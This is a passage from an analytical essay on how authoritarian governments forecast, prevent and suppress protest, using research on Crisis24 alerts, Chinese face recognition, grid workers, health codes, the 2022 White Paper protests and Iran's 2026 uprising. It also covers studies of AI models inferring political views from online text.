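Prevention is hard to measure because a protest that never happened leaves little evidence. Andirin and colleagues used alerts from Crisis24, a company that warns its clients about events that could disrupt travel and business. The alerts cover 2010 to 2019, and on average they preceded about half of a country's protest days.

In the model, a government willing to block protests would never let an announced one go ahead. Andirin and colleagues therefore gave a country a score of 0 for any month in which the alerts flagged a protest in advance, and 1 for any other month. A score of 0 is good evidence that the government tolerates at least some protest, but a score of 1 is much weaker evidence of prevention, because a month in which nobody wanted to protest also scores 1. This is why they describe the score as an upper limit.

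Crisis24 also misses many protests. Its alerts covered only 24 percent of those that a specialist database recorded in large Iranian cities. If it missed the only announced protest in a month, the government would seem to have acted more preventively than it did.

Andirin and colleagues tried to improve the score with a forecasting model that also used web searches, news and social media. The results hardly changed, because most of the predictive information was already in the advance alerts. A secret police force with informers would have had better information than any of these sources provided.

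The score did follow known crackdowns fairly well. In Bahrain it rose during the martial law of March to June 2011, although protests and clashes continued all year. Across seven episodes of martial law or emergency rule, the share of months without an announced protest rose by 37 percentage points in the six months after repression increased in practice. Suppression became less common over the same period. When Andirin and colleagues used the official dates of emergency rule instead, the rise was only 15 points, which could have been chance. The larger figure depends on their judgment of when repression began and ended in practice. But official dates can be misleading. Thailand, for example, lifted martial law in April 2015 but kept similar restrictions on protest.

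They also compared the scores with international sanctions over human rights or democracy. The rate of new sanctions was about 6.5 per 1,000 in months when protests took place without prevention or suppression, and about 5 per 1,000 higher in the month after a government suppressed a protest. There was no clear increase after prevention. However, the estimates are so imprecise that the true effects of prevention and suppression could be equal. The data don't show whether any government used prevention to avoid sanctions.

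### Richer governments and prevention

In the model, a government prevents more protest if protests become easier to block or if it has more to lose. Extra revenue could do both, because it pays for police and makes holding power more valuable. To test this, Andirin and colleagues looked at changes in the world prices of each country's commodity exports, such as oil or copper. Most countries are too small for their own protests to affect these prices.

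Across 90 countries outside the OECD, a rise of about 10 percent in export prices increased the share of months without an announced protest by 4.5 percentage points (95 percent range 1.4 to 7.7). It also raised government revenue by about 8 percent. Suppression did not increase in the same way. Some evidence suggests the effect on prevention was larger where the opposition was stronger, which would make sense if rulers spend on prevention mainly when they feel threatened.

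A commodity boom might also make citizens better off and less inclined to protest, which would raise the score even if governments blocked no protests. This is less likely because export prices had almost no effect on the wider economy in the first year, while prevention rose within the year. Controlling for how often protests took place reduced the estimated effect in the yearly data by about a quarter. The data cover governments' revenue but not how they spent it, so some of the money could still have gone to handouts that kept people at home.

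*Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, on the *Journal of Politics* blog, describes almost the opposite pattern, in which autocrats turn to repression in bad times because they can no longer afford public goods and patronage. Both patterns could be real, since closing squares and watching organisers takes money and staff, while a government running out of both can still use arbitrary violence.

### Officials with their own interests

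Rulers depend on security officers to act on a warning, and those officers have their own interests. Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model two ways officers can enrich themselves. They can use political influence to take a larger share of the ruler's gains from power, or they can make money through corruption that leaves those gains untouched. In the model, both the ruler and the officers are better off when political influence is the only option, even though influence cuts into the ruler's gains. The ruler is also more likely to stay in power, because opportunities for corruption distort the officers' incentives to prevent threats.

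The blocking rule suggests one way a ruler could have an accurate forecast and still get the wrong response. Suppose an officer earns most of his income from bribes that he could collect under any ruler, so he would lose 2 from a protest instead of 20. If he still loses 1 by blocking it, he will wait until the chance of a protest is above 50 percent, while the ruler would want him to act at 5 percent. An officer can also be too quick to act. If shopkeepers bear most of the loss from a closed square and he bears only 0.1, but he would lose 20 from a protest, he will close the square whenever the chance of a protest is above 0.5 percent.

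Some officials also know things the ruler does not. According to *Functionaries of Repression* (2025), some protests are "ungovernable", meaning that the officials on the spot cannot control them with the tactics they have. Officials who can recognise these protests are more effective, but they can also use that knowledge to defy orders. Even with a forecast of the date and place, a ruler in the capital can't easily tell whether an official who says a crowd is too big to stop is being honest or doesn't want to try.

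### Repression or concession

The government in the prevention model can block or suppress a protest, but it can't address the grievance behind it. Real governments can, for example by cancelling a fare rise or spending more on hospitals. Researchers disagree about whether better information makes them more likely to do so.

Xu argues that surveillance makes a government less likely to prevent protest by spending on public services. A protest needs radicals, who are willing to organise it, and moderates, who supply the numbers. If the government can't tell them apart, it can't arrest only the radicals, so it spends money on public services that keep the moderates content. Buying off the radicals individually would not work well, because they are expensive to win over, they may protest again after taking the money, and the ruler may stop paying once the danger has passed. When surveillance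 reveals who the radicals are, arresting them becomes cheaper than keeping everybody else happy.

How accurate surveillance must be for a government to choose arrests over public services depends on the cost of each. Suppose 1,000 people are discontented and ten of them are radicals. Contenting the other 990 through public services costs 1 per person, or about 1,000 in total, and detaining someone costs 20. If the police must detain 100 people to catch all ten radicals, repression costs 2,000 and the government will choose public services. If they need to detain only 40, it costs 800 and the government will choose arrests. The choice changes when about one in five of the people detained is a radical. Tools that are far from perfect could therefore be enough to change the policy, though this calculation doesn't include any new radicals the detentions might create.

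To test the theory, Xu compared Chinese counties where the Golden Shield, the national police surveillance system, was complete with counties where it was not. Counties with the system spent roughly 4 to 12 percent more on public security, and their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. The shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, which Xu takes as a sign that counties were not simply moving money between budgets.

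The evidence on public services themselves is weaker. Counties that piloted street cameras in a later phase had about 2 percent fewer hospital beds than expected, but no clear difference in welfare centres, welfare beds or pupil numbers. The largest falls were in grain, cotton and oil crops, which Xu uses as a measure of government support for farming. But the camera programme was designed for cities, and places that were becoming more urban may have been growing fewer crops anyway. Xu's findings therefore give stronger support to the claim that surveillance increased repression than to the claim that it reduced concessions.

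Muthiah and colleagues, who developed the Latin American forecasting system EMBERS, hoped it would help governments address grievances before people protested. They argue that governments can learn from protests how strongly people feel, because protesting requires sacrifices that answering a poll does not. If officials learned of a grievance early and dealt with it, organisers might cancel the march, and the country would avoid lost working hours and possible violence. They accept that non-democratic governments could abuse such a system, but note that theories of dictatorship often attribute violent collapse to rulers' ignorance of what citizens think. With better information, some rulers might negotiate their way out of power, as happened without civil war in countries including Brazil, Chile and Uruguay.

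Those transitions took place without forecasting systems, so they show that rulers can negotiate but not that forecasts would encourage them to. Conceding to a forecast also means acting on weaker evidence of a grievance, because protesting takes effort and risk, whereas anyone can announce a protest. If governments gave way to announcements, more groups would make them, and officials would find it harder to tell which grievances mattered most. Governments do not always keep their concessions either. After the Brazilian protests of June 2013, President Dilma Rousseff proposed a plebiscite on political reform and later abandoned it.

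The earlier example of weak and strong clues shows why a forecast might discourage concessions. With weak clues, the government lost about 500 over 1,000 occasions to closures and protests combined, so it would give up as much as that to remove the grievance. With strong clues, it could control protest with a loss of only about 71, so it would give up no more than that.

A forecast could lead a ruler who badly underestimates the public's anger to make concessions. If the Shah had learned in 1978 how many Iranians agreed with the demonstrators, he would have seen that a protest could do him far more harm than he had assumed, and he might have offered more while there was still time. A survey of hidden opinion could give a ruler this information. A list of protest dates, places and organisers is mainly useful to the police and gives the ruler less reason to compromise.

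## What surveillance and early repression have done to protest

Police tend to put cameras and informers where they expect trouble, which makes the effect of surveillance hard to measure. Suppose that without surveillance, one city would have 100 protests a year and another would have 20. Police install cameras only in the first city, which prevents 60 of its protests. The first city would then have 40 protests and the second 20, so a simple comparison would suggest that cameras double the number of protests, even though they cut it by 60 percent.

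### Protests that leave no record

In *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, Ritter and Conrad describe two ways repression can keep protests out of the data. A government may stop people from organising, through curfews, bans on assembly or arrests of leaders, and a researcher then sees repression without protest. Or people may stay at home because they expect violence, and the researcher sees neither. People who march despite a government's efforts to stop them are unusually determined. More force may not deter them, so some governments make concessions instead.

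Their rainfall comparison avoids part of this problem if rain affects repression only by keeping people off the streets. The daily records cover African provinces between 1990 and 2012 and American states between 1974 and 1995. The figures below are from a 2024 correction to *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, which fixed two errors and left the conclusions unchanged.

| Data | Effect of one more protest on the measure of repression | 95 percent range |
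|---|---|---|
| African provinces, without using rain | 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.24 |
| African non-democracies, using rain | 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.11 |
| African democracies, using rain | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| American states, using rain | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.43 |

In a simple comparison, protest seems to lead to repression everywhere in Africa. When Ritter and Conrad use rainfall to estimate this effect, it disappears in the non-democracies, where they expect governments to repress in advance. The protests that still take place there are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how those governments treat dissent in general.

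The results only partly fit the idea that rain keeps people at home, however, which makes the comparison less reliable. Once annual rainfall is taken into account, wetter days had less protest in African non-democracies, as expected, but slightly more in African democracies and American states. The method also cannot count the protests that governments prevented.

### Face recognition in Chinese cities

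Police technology raises the same difficulty because police buy more of it after unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts between security agencies and face-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it rather than anticipating it.

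Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether the same push towards unrest, in this case from the weather, had less effect where the police already owned more face recognition. A statistical procedure chose the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted local unrest, often together with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The police can't choose the weather, so the amount of unrest they face is partly a matter of chance.

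In a prefecture with an average amount of equipment, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest added about 17 episodes in a quarter. The table shows how far extra equipment reduced that number, using figures converted from the study's standardised results.

| One standard deviation more of | Extra episodes with average equipment | Extra episodes with more equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | 17 | 13 |
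| Police face recognition and cameras together | 17 | 6 |
| Face recognition bought by other agencies, such as hospitals and schools | 17 | 17 |

More police face recognition cut the effect of weather on unrest by about a quarter, and combining it with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half. The cameras alone did not reduce unrest. The last row is a check against another explanation, that well-run cities bought more technology and also had calmer streets. If that explained the results, purchases by hospitals and schools should have had a similar effect.

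The size of the effect is uncertain. For police face recognition alone, the 95 percent range runs from almost nothing to about half. Prefectures averaged 2.4 episodes a quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5, so the estimate probably depends heavily on a few prefectures with many episodes. Only about one in four episodes was a protest. The rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats, though the results were similar for all three types.

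The study also measured surges of unrest rather than the overall level. In average weather, extra police face recognition made almost no difference to unrest. Where police had more of both face recognition and cameras, unrest in average weather was higher by about five episodes a quarter, probably because police had bought the equipment in response to earlier trouble. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the equipment limited outbreaks when conditions favoured them, but not the claim that well-equipped prefectures had less unrest overall.

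The weather was random, but purchases of face recognition were not, and a police force that buys it may also recruit informers or visit more activists at home. Beraja and colleagues checked whether police hiring, past unrest or local leaders' career prospects could explain the result, and none of them did. Informers don't appear in procurement records, so the study can't rule out their effect. Beraja and colleagues also don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

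The study lists three ways the police might use face recognition against unrest: recognising new faces at a protest, tracking suspicious people in their daily lives, and frightening off people who might have joined. It can't separate these, but the result for cameras suggests that the fear of being filmed was not enough by itself. People may still be more afraid of a camera when they know software can identify them. None of the three uses requires predicting when a protest will happen.

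*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented in August 2026, reaches similar conclusions with much more detailed data. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city.

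In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protest within 200 metres. There were signs that some of it moved to between 200 and 400 metres away, so people who fear a camera may protest nearby instead.

The paper attributes the larger citywide fall to police identifying organisers and stepping in before a protest can grow. This explanation fits the finding that cameras need software to be effective. But the evidence is indirect, because the data cover purchases, cameras and protests but not police visits or arrests. Cities that buy face recognition may also differ from those that don't, a problem that the weather comparison by Beraja and colleagues handles better.

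### The officials who follow up

After software identifies an organiser, someone still has to visit them in person. In Chinese cities this is often a grid worker, a local employee responsible for a small area of households. According to *Under Watchful Eyes*, grid workers visit people whom the authorities consider a threat to stability, record who moves in and out, settle complaints, and deal with early signs of collective action. They lose points and pay if they fail at these duties.

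Grid workers have good reason to skip dull or risky visits and falsely report making them. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises research on this problem by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University. Many cities now track their grid workers by GPS and require them to upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Using 51,611 government contracts, Zhang's team found a statistically significant fall in protest in cities that monitored grid workers digitally. This means the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small.

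This effect comes from officials doing more of the work their superiors already expected of them, not from better forecasts or greater public fear of cameras. Some of that work may not be repression. A grid worker might help a family recover unpaid wages, which removes their reason to protest, or warn them to stay at home, which leaves the grievance in place. The number of protests falls in both cases, so the count alone can't show which response the surveillance encouraged.

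### Detentions around sensitive dates

Police can also prevent protests using only a calendar. Truex (2019), in *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*, studied detentions of Chinese dissidents from 1998 to 2014. He attributed more than 20 percent of them to events that give people an obvious occasion to gather. These detentions tended to be shorter than others and to rely less on formal criminal procedures, which suggests the police mainly wanted to keep people off the streets until the date had passed. Detentions in Tibet followed a different calendar, so the police seem to adjust their timing to the group they are worried about.

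These detentions depend on prediction, but Truex measured how many people the police detained, not how many protests they prevented. China still has nearly 30 percent more protests on the anniversaries of failed pro-democracy movements than on other days. Without the detentions, there might have been many more. The number might also have been about the same, because the police mostly detain known dissidents and other people can remember the date too.

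Governments also target the work that comes before a protest. Ritter and Conrad cite Sullivan (2015) for evidence that authorities repress people who distribute information, raise money and recruit. If this succeeds, no crowd forms, so the public doesn't see one attacked. Repression of this kind may therefore cause less public anger than killings like those in Bangladesh in 2024, where more deaths led to more protests after a video of a student's killing had spread.

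### When repression leads to more protest

Repression can backfire even when it takes place out of sight. In *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, Steinert and Dworschak (2022) studied East Germany between 1984 and 1989 and found that political imprisonment made protest in 1989 more likely. They argue that imprisonment helped the opposition get people to act together.

A town with many discontented people could have both more political prisoners and more protest, even if imprisonment had no effect. To allow for this, Steinert and Dworschak used the Stasi's archival records of local surveillance operations as a sign of hidden dissent. If the Stasi overlooked some discontented towns, though, discontent could still explain part of the apparent effect of imprisonment.

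In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2021), Hager and Krakowski studied Upper Silesia in communist Poland between 1945 and 1989. In the 2021 figures, each additional secret police officer in a community was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage. They corrected three errors in the study in 2024.

The same officers could reduce sabotage and increase protest. A few people can carry out sabotage if they keep it secret, and an officer nearby makes secrecy harder. A protest takes place in the open and needs many people. If the officer's presence angers the community, it could bring in more participants than it frightens away.

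These findings are compatible with those on face recognition in China. People know when the state has imprisoned a neighbour, and they may remember it for years, whereas a camera can match a face without anyone noticing. The studies also cover different lengths of time. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest in the same quarter as the weather, while the East German study examined the long-term effects of imprisonment. A police force could face fewer protests this quarter and still add to the anger behind an uprising years later.

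Fear of surveillance may also wear off. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that surveillance in China makes people more obedient in everyday life because they watch themselves and each other, but that this effect weakens as people get used to the surveillance and reconsider the risk of breaking rules. If they are right, a study done soon after a city installs its equipment will overestimate the lasting effect.

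### Two uprisings under heavy surveillance

China in November 2022 and Iran in January 2026 both had extensive surveillance, and both had nationwide protests. These cases show that surveillance doesn't always prevent mass protest, but they don't show how often it does. A researcher would see the same two uprisings if there had been only two potential uprisings and surveillance had stopped neither, or if there had been 100 and it had stopped 98.

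The cases are more useful for finding out whether each government failed because it lacked a warning, the names of the people involved, or the means to stop them. Researchers could better test the technology itself by comparing Chinese cities with more and less face recognition during the same week of November 2022, when all were under the same national covid policy.

### The White Paper protests

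On 24 November 2022, a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many people in China believed that lockdown barriers had stopped the victims from escaping, and protests spread to several cities within days.

Officials already had signs of serious anger. The lockdowns had gone on for nearly three years. In October, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount, banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge had attacked the surveillance state and called for resistance to the "dictator". A forecaster could reasonably have called the risk of protest high, but could not have foreseen the fire or how people would interpret it. The Stasi had been in a similar position before the Leipzig marches.

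In Shanghai, people gathered for a vigil on a road named after Ürümqi. Like the church in Leipzig, it was an obvious meeting place, and there was no central committee for the police to arrest. Many held up blank sheets of paper. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that the sheets expressed dissent without any forbidden words, so suppressing the protests took more effort. Software that searches for banned words can't flag a blank sheet, but its meaning was common knowledge in the crowd.

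On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of covid restrictions since the start of the pandemic. The protests probably hastened the decision but were not the only reason. Economic and administrative strain was growing, and Beijing had already relaxed some rules on 11 November. While easing the restrictions, the government detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed public discussion of the protests.

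Surveillance therefore mainly helped police identify participants afterwards, through cameras and phone trackers. Police visits and warnings may have prevented a second wave of protest. But the government removed the main grievance at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of being traced mattered.

The authorities also pursued groups that formed after the White Paper protests, such as Chinese Youth Stand for Tibet. CIVICUS Monitor reports that police arrested one of its members, 22-year-old Zhang Yadi, in July 2025, when she was back in China for the summer. She had edited a Chinese-language website on Tibetan rights while studying in France. If convicted of inciting separatism, she faces up to five years in prison, or up to 15 if the court considers her a ringleader.

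### Iran's uprising of January 2026

Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025, after the currency fell sharply and food prices soared. Traders in the bazaars went on strike, and protesters soon demanded the end of the Islamic Republic. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the protests as the largest since 1979, with millions on the streets across all 31 provinces.

The government had plenty of warning before the protests reached their peak. The economic crisis was obvious, and people had been protesting for eleven days by 8 January. Security forces shot protesters dead in Azna on 1 January and in Malekshahi on 3 January, but the protests kept growing. Much of the coordination was public. Shopkeepers closed their shops together, and people chanted from rooftops. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, called for people to come out on the evenings of 8 and 9 January, so officials could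 forecast a protest on those dates without software.

On 8 January the Iranian authorities cut off the internet, many telephone lines and even the National Information Network, the country's domestic network. The shutdown made it harder for protesters to coordinate and for news of killings to get out, but it probably also deprived officials of posts and messages that could have shown where people were gathering. In *After Six Months*, Ilves (2026) writes that security forces killed thousands of protesters in two days. They had put down most of the protests by 16 January.

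Estimates of the death toll range from about 3,000 to 36,500. The highest figure comes from Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000. The group Iran Human Rights has published a list of more than 4,200 dead. It spent months comparing sources and checking the victims' identities, according to Radio Farda's *Iran Human Rights Publishes List of More Than 4,200 Killed*.

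Such a list is best treated as a minimum, because the blackout and fear of the authorities would have kept some deaths from becoming known. The lowest estimates are therefore almost certainly too low, but the list can't show whether the true number is closer to 5,000 or 30,000.

A UN fact-finding mission has also investigated the killings, which it said took place on a shocking scale in all 31 provinces (Radio Farda, *UN Fact-Finding Committee*). It concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity (The National, *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says*, 2026).

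Anastasopoulos and Lian use Iran as an example of the limits of AI. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code. Many women continued to break it, which is good evidence that identification doesn't always frighten people into obeying. The cameras also did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, but this is weaker evidence of AI's limits, because cameras designed to detect uncovered hair can't forecast a protest or identify its organisers.

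Their comparison between surveillance and violence is more convincing. The government failed to prevent the crowds from forming and stayed in power by using live ammunition and foreign militias against them. It had enough armed men who were willing to shoot. With millions of people on the streets, a better list of suspects would have made little difference.

Courts then began sentencing protesters to death. *Five January protest detainees face execution in northeast Iran* (Heidarkhani, 2026) reported in August that five people in Mashhad and nearby Shandiz had received death sentences or were at risk of them. Ilves wrote in July that dozens of prisoners connected with the protests had been sentenced to death. Police could have identified these people from cameras, phone records or informers, or arrested them on the spot, so the sentences are not evidence that surveillance technology worked.

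The killings and death sentences did not end protest in Iran. Protests broke out again on 21 February, a week before the American and Israeli attack, and on 17 November. The latest protests were still going on in early December.

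## How fear, evasion and official reporting distort the data

A system that predicts unrest learns from records of what people have said and done. Under a dictatorship, many of the people who produce those records have reasons to mislead whoever reads them. Citizens hide their opinions and change their habits, and officials adjust their reports to please their superiors. More powerful software could make the resulting errors worse or avoid them, depending on which records it uses.

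### The dictator's information problem

Rulers had this problem long before computers. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, argues that a dictator can't know whether people worship him sincerely or only because he has power over them. The Roman emperor Nero was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every available prize for it and dinner guests begged him to sing, so he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

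Wintrobe also claimed that more powerful dictators have more to fear, because frightened subjects hide more from them. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, examine this claim with a model in which repression has two effects. It makes people more likely to show support for a ruler they dislike, and it makes it cheaper for him to mobilise his security forces before anyone challenges him. Let *p* be the chance that the ruler is popular, and *q* the chance that the public shows support for an unpopular ruler. A popular ruler always sees support. After seeing it, both he and the opposition put the chance that he is popular at

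*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If nobody dares to show dislike, *q* is 1 and the answer is just *p*, so the cheering has told them nothing.

In the invented example below, the ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular. Holding power gives either side a payoff of 1, and challenging the ruler lowers the opposition's payoff by 0.3. The opposition therefore challenges a ruler who hasn't mobilised if he is more than 30 percent likely to be unpopular.

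| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler sees support | Chance that he is popular, once he sees support | Cost of mobilising | What happens after a show of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 87% | 0.9 | He doesn't mobilise and nobody challenges him |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 0.6 | He doesn't mobilise, the opposition challenges him, and he falls 43% of the time |
| High | 90% | 43% | 0.1 | He mobilises every time, and 43% of the time he didn't need to |

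In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, the moderately repressive ruler is in the most danger. They compare him to Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Romanian leader, who spoke in December 1989 to a crowd that his party officials had gathered. The crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days. The most repressive ruler knows least about his popularity but stays in power, because he can mobilise whether or not he needs to. Wintrobe was right that repression keeps a ruler ignorant of his popularity, but in this model that ignorance doesn't always make him less secure.

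Dictators have also found ways to learn more about public discontent. NCUSCR, an American organisation that promotes understanding of China, summarises Martin Dimitrov's argument that communist regimes became good at measuring discontent through the party, state security and internal journalism. The Stasi's reports on the public mood were one example. Gehlbach and colleagues add that partly competitive elections reveal some discontent in a form the ruler can control.

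### Learning from performed loyalty

Comparing survey methods gives some idea of how many people hide their political views. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports that more than 90 percent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly. With the more anonymous list method, support was between 50 and 70 percent, and even that is an upper limit. A model trained on the direct answers would wrongly count at least a fifth of the population as supporters.

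The more a government represses people, the less it can learn about them from its data, and the worse its AI performs. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Yang tested the idea on 10 million Weibo posts, using a Chinese social media company's model for judging how politically sensitive a post is. The model became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Training it on more posts from censored platforms hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users improved it significantly.

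Foreign data can't fill the whole gap. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) points out that people inside China often discuss politics in different language from people on Western platforms. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, argues that AI can't censor ideas missing from its data, and gives the blank sheets of the White Paper protests as an example.

Yang's experiment tested censorship, not forecasting. A censor's software has to recognise sensitive posts, whereas a forecaster may only need to detect a rise in the number of posts, as in the Weibo alarm for strikes. But a forecaster's software would have the same weakness in a crisis, when people start using words it was not trained to detect. Current language models may do better than the company's model did, because they were trained on far more text and can often infer what an unfamiliar expression means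 from its context.

Chinese regulation could make language models worse at detecting dissent. According to Ryan and colleagues, a national standard requires providers of generative AI to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable information". The rule is meant to keep chatbots from repeating dissent, but a model trained on little dissent may also be worse at recognising it. A security agency could avoid this by training its own model on unfiltered text. Ryan and colleagues also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and found that companies still rely on people for cultural and political judgement, though they expect better technology to reduce this need.

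### When people change their behaviour

Even honestly reported data go out of date once the police act on them, because people learn what attracts attention and change how they speak, where they go or which services they use. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Suppose 1,000 people use a certain phrase online, and 100 of them, or 10 percent, go to protests, compared with 1 percent of everybody else. The phrase is a useful signal. Then the police begin visiting people who use it. Of the 100 protesters, 90 drop the phrase because they have something to hide, but only 300 of the other 900 users do. The phrase now has 610 users, of whom 10, or 1.6 percent, protest, so it is almost useless as a signal even though there are as many protesters as before.

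The police can retrain the model, but they need new examples of protesters, which may arrive slowly. They can also treat withdrawal as suspicious, as Xinjiang's IJOP did when it flagged people who had stopped using smartphones. This makes avoidance riskier but also casts suspicion on people who stopped for ordinary reasons, such as a broken phone or a lack of money.

### Officials and vendors

A central government can't check every local report, so it uses statistics to judge its subordinates. *Juking the Stats* explains that officials who know this have a reason to manipulate the figures. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that officials may suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate threats when leaders demand vigilance. The predictions of a model trained on both kinds of report would reflect changes in what leaders demand as well as changes in unrest. Companies that sell prediction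 software can add to the confusion by overstating its accuracy.

The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn the concentration of information, a weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, into a decisive advantage. Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that it could make a ruler's errors worse. Their evidence includes the start of the covid pandemic. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China had built an online system for reporting diseases, but officials in Wuhan didn't use it. They punished a doctor who gave an early warning and kept announcing that there were no new cases until important local political meetings had ended.

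Farrell, Newman and Wallace worry most about feedback. If software learns from arrest records who is likely to be a dissident, it will send the police back to the groups they already suspect, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the suspicion. For example, two towns might have the same number of dissidents, but past prejudice has produced 60 percent of the arrests in town A. If the software divides officers in proportion to past arrests, and each officer makes the same number of arrests, town A's share will stay at 60 percent. If the software favours the apparently more dangerous town more strongly, by using the square of past arrests, town A's share will rise to 69, 84 and then 96 percent in successive rounds, leaving the government with almost no information about town B.

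Democracies have this problem too, but people there can protest, sue or talk to journalists. In a dictatorship, the ruler and the software may have the same bias, and fewer people can safely point it out. Farrell later described the article's arguments as "plausibility claims", and the article does not measure how often such loops occur. A government could also limit them by sending some officers to places chosen at random, though superiors might not welcome a report of trouble in a supposedly quiet town.

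### Henan's health codes

A government can rely less on local reports by collecting data automatically. But officials may still be able to change what the system records, as they did in Henan in 2022.

Several rural banks in the province stopped cash withdrawals in April of that year, and customers began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. Everyone in China then needed a health code on their phone to enter public places or use transport. A red code was supposed to mean that its owner had covid or had been in contact with a case. In June, depositors who had followed the covid rules found their codes had turned red. Shanghai Daily's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that some arrived with a green code that turned red after officials identified them as depositors with a grievance.

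The city's disciplinary commission confirmed that officials had given red codes to 1,317 people. Zhang reports in the *South China Morning Post* that the officials were in charge of "social control" on the city's covid task force. The commission punished the two senior officials who made the decision and the three others who carried it out.

The codes controlled people quickly, even far away. Only 446 of the 1,317 were in Zhengzhou, according to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, so about two-thirds received their red codes elsewhere. Central Banking's *Chinese authorities step in amid banking crisis in Henan* reports that officials took some would-be protesters to a quarantine hotel as soon as they arrived, then put them on trains home. But the codes did not return anyone's savings, and hundreds of depositors still reached the city over those months.

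The damage to trust spread well beyond the depositors. Hong Kong Free Press' *China Covid pass system allegedly used to block protest* (2022) describes furious condemnation online from people who had to use the same codes every day. Even the state-run China Daily, in *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, reported the finding that officials had turned codes red for "non-epidemic reasons". The punishments might have repaired some trust if the practice had stopped, but Feng (2022), in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*, reported new red codes weeks later.

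The false codes also distorted the data. If a health model were trained on 1,000 genuine red codes and these 1,317 false ones, 57 percent of the people labelled as covid risks would be bank customers. Protest data would have the opposite problem, because it would undercount the people willing to protest. A depositor who stayed at home because of a red code would look, in the records, like someone who had never meant to protest. Software trained on those records could underestimate how likely people are to protest when they lose their savings.

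### What behaviour reveals

Stated opinions and official reports are much easier to falsify than data on location, purchases, contacts and private messages. Someone can easily praise the leader in a survey, but they still have to go to work, buy food and phone relatives, and faking all of this for months would take enormous effort. Language models also let a government read far more private messages than human analysts could, and these messages may contain opinions that people would never express in public.

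This is the best reply to Farrell, Newman and Wallace, and its strength depends on how accurately behaviour reveals political attitudes. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* provides some of the most direct evidence. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, classified 3,511 Debate.org users and about 2,000 Reddit users as Republicans or Democrats. The table gives its F1 scores, where random guessing would score 0.5.

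| What the model read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| A single text | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| A user's texts on topics other than politics | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A user's texts on politics | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Reading several texts by the same person helped a lot, especially when the model relied on the ones it was most confident about. On Debate.org, posts about religion were almost as revealing as posts about politics, while posts about sport and music were less revealing. Some clues were cultural references, such as Tesla and Taylor Swift, that have become politically charged in the United States.

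A score of 0.80 here means the model correctly identified the party of roughly four in five users. But the Reddit users were easy to classify, because the researchers chose people whose comments were popular in openly partisan groups. These users had no reason to hide their party, and there were only two parties to choose from.

Records of what people do online seem to reveal less when they leave out what people write. Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data*, compared 19 million website visits by 1,003 people in Germany with the same people's survey answers, and could identify their attitudes only to a limited extent. Their best model could predict interest in politics and attitudes towards democracy, but the results depended on its settings. They explain that the same visit can have opposite meanings, since someone looking at job advertisements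 may be unemployed or may be a professional keeping an eye on the market. The study counted visits to broad categories of website, so software that analysed the content of the pages might do better.

*Predicting demographics, moral foundations, and human values from digital behaviours* (2024) found that the browsing and phone use of 7,633 Americans predicted characteristics such as age and gender well, but moral traits and values less well. A government usually has people's ages on file already, so the most accurate predictions would add little to what it knows.

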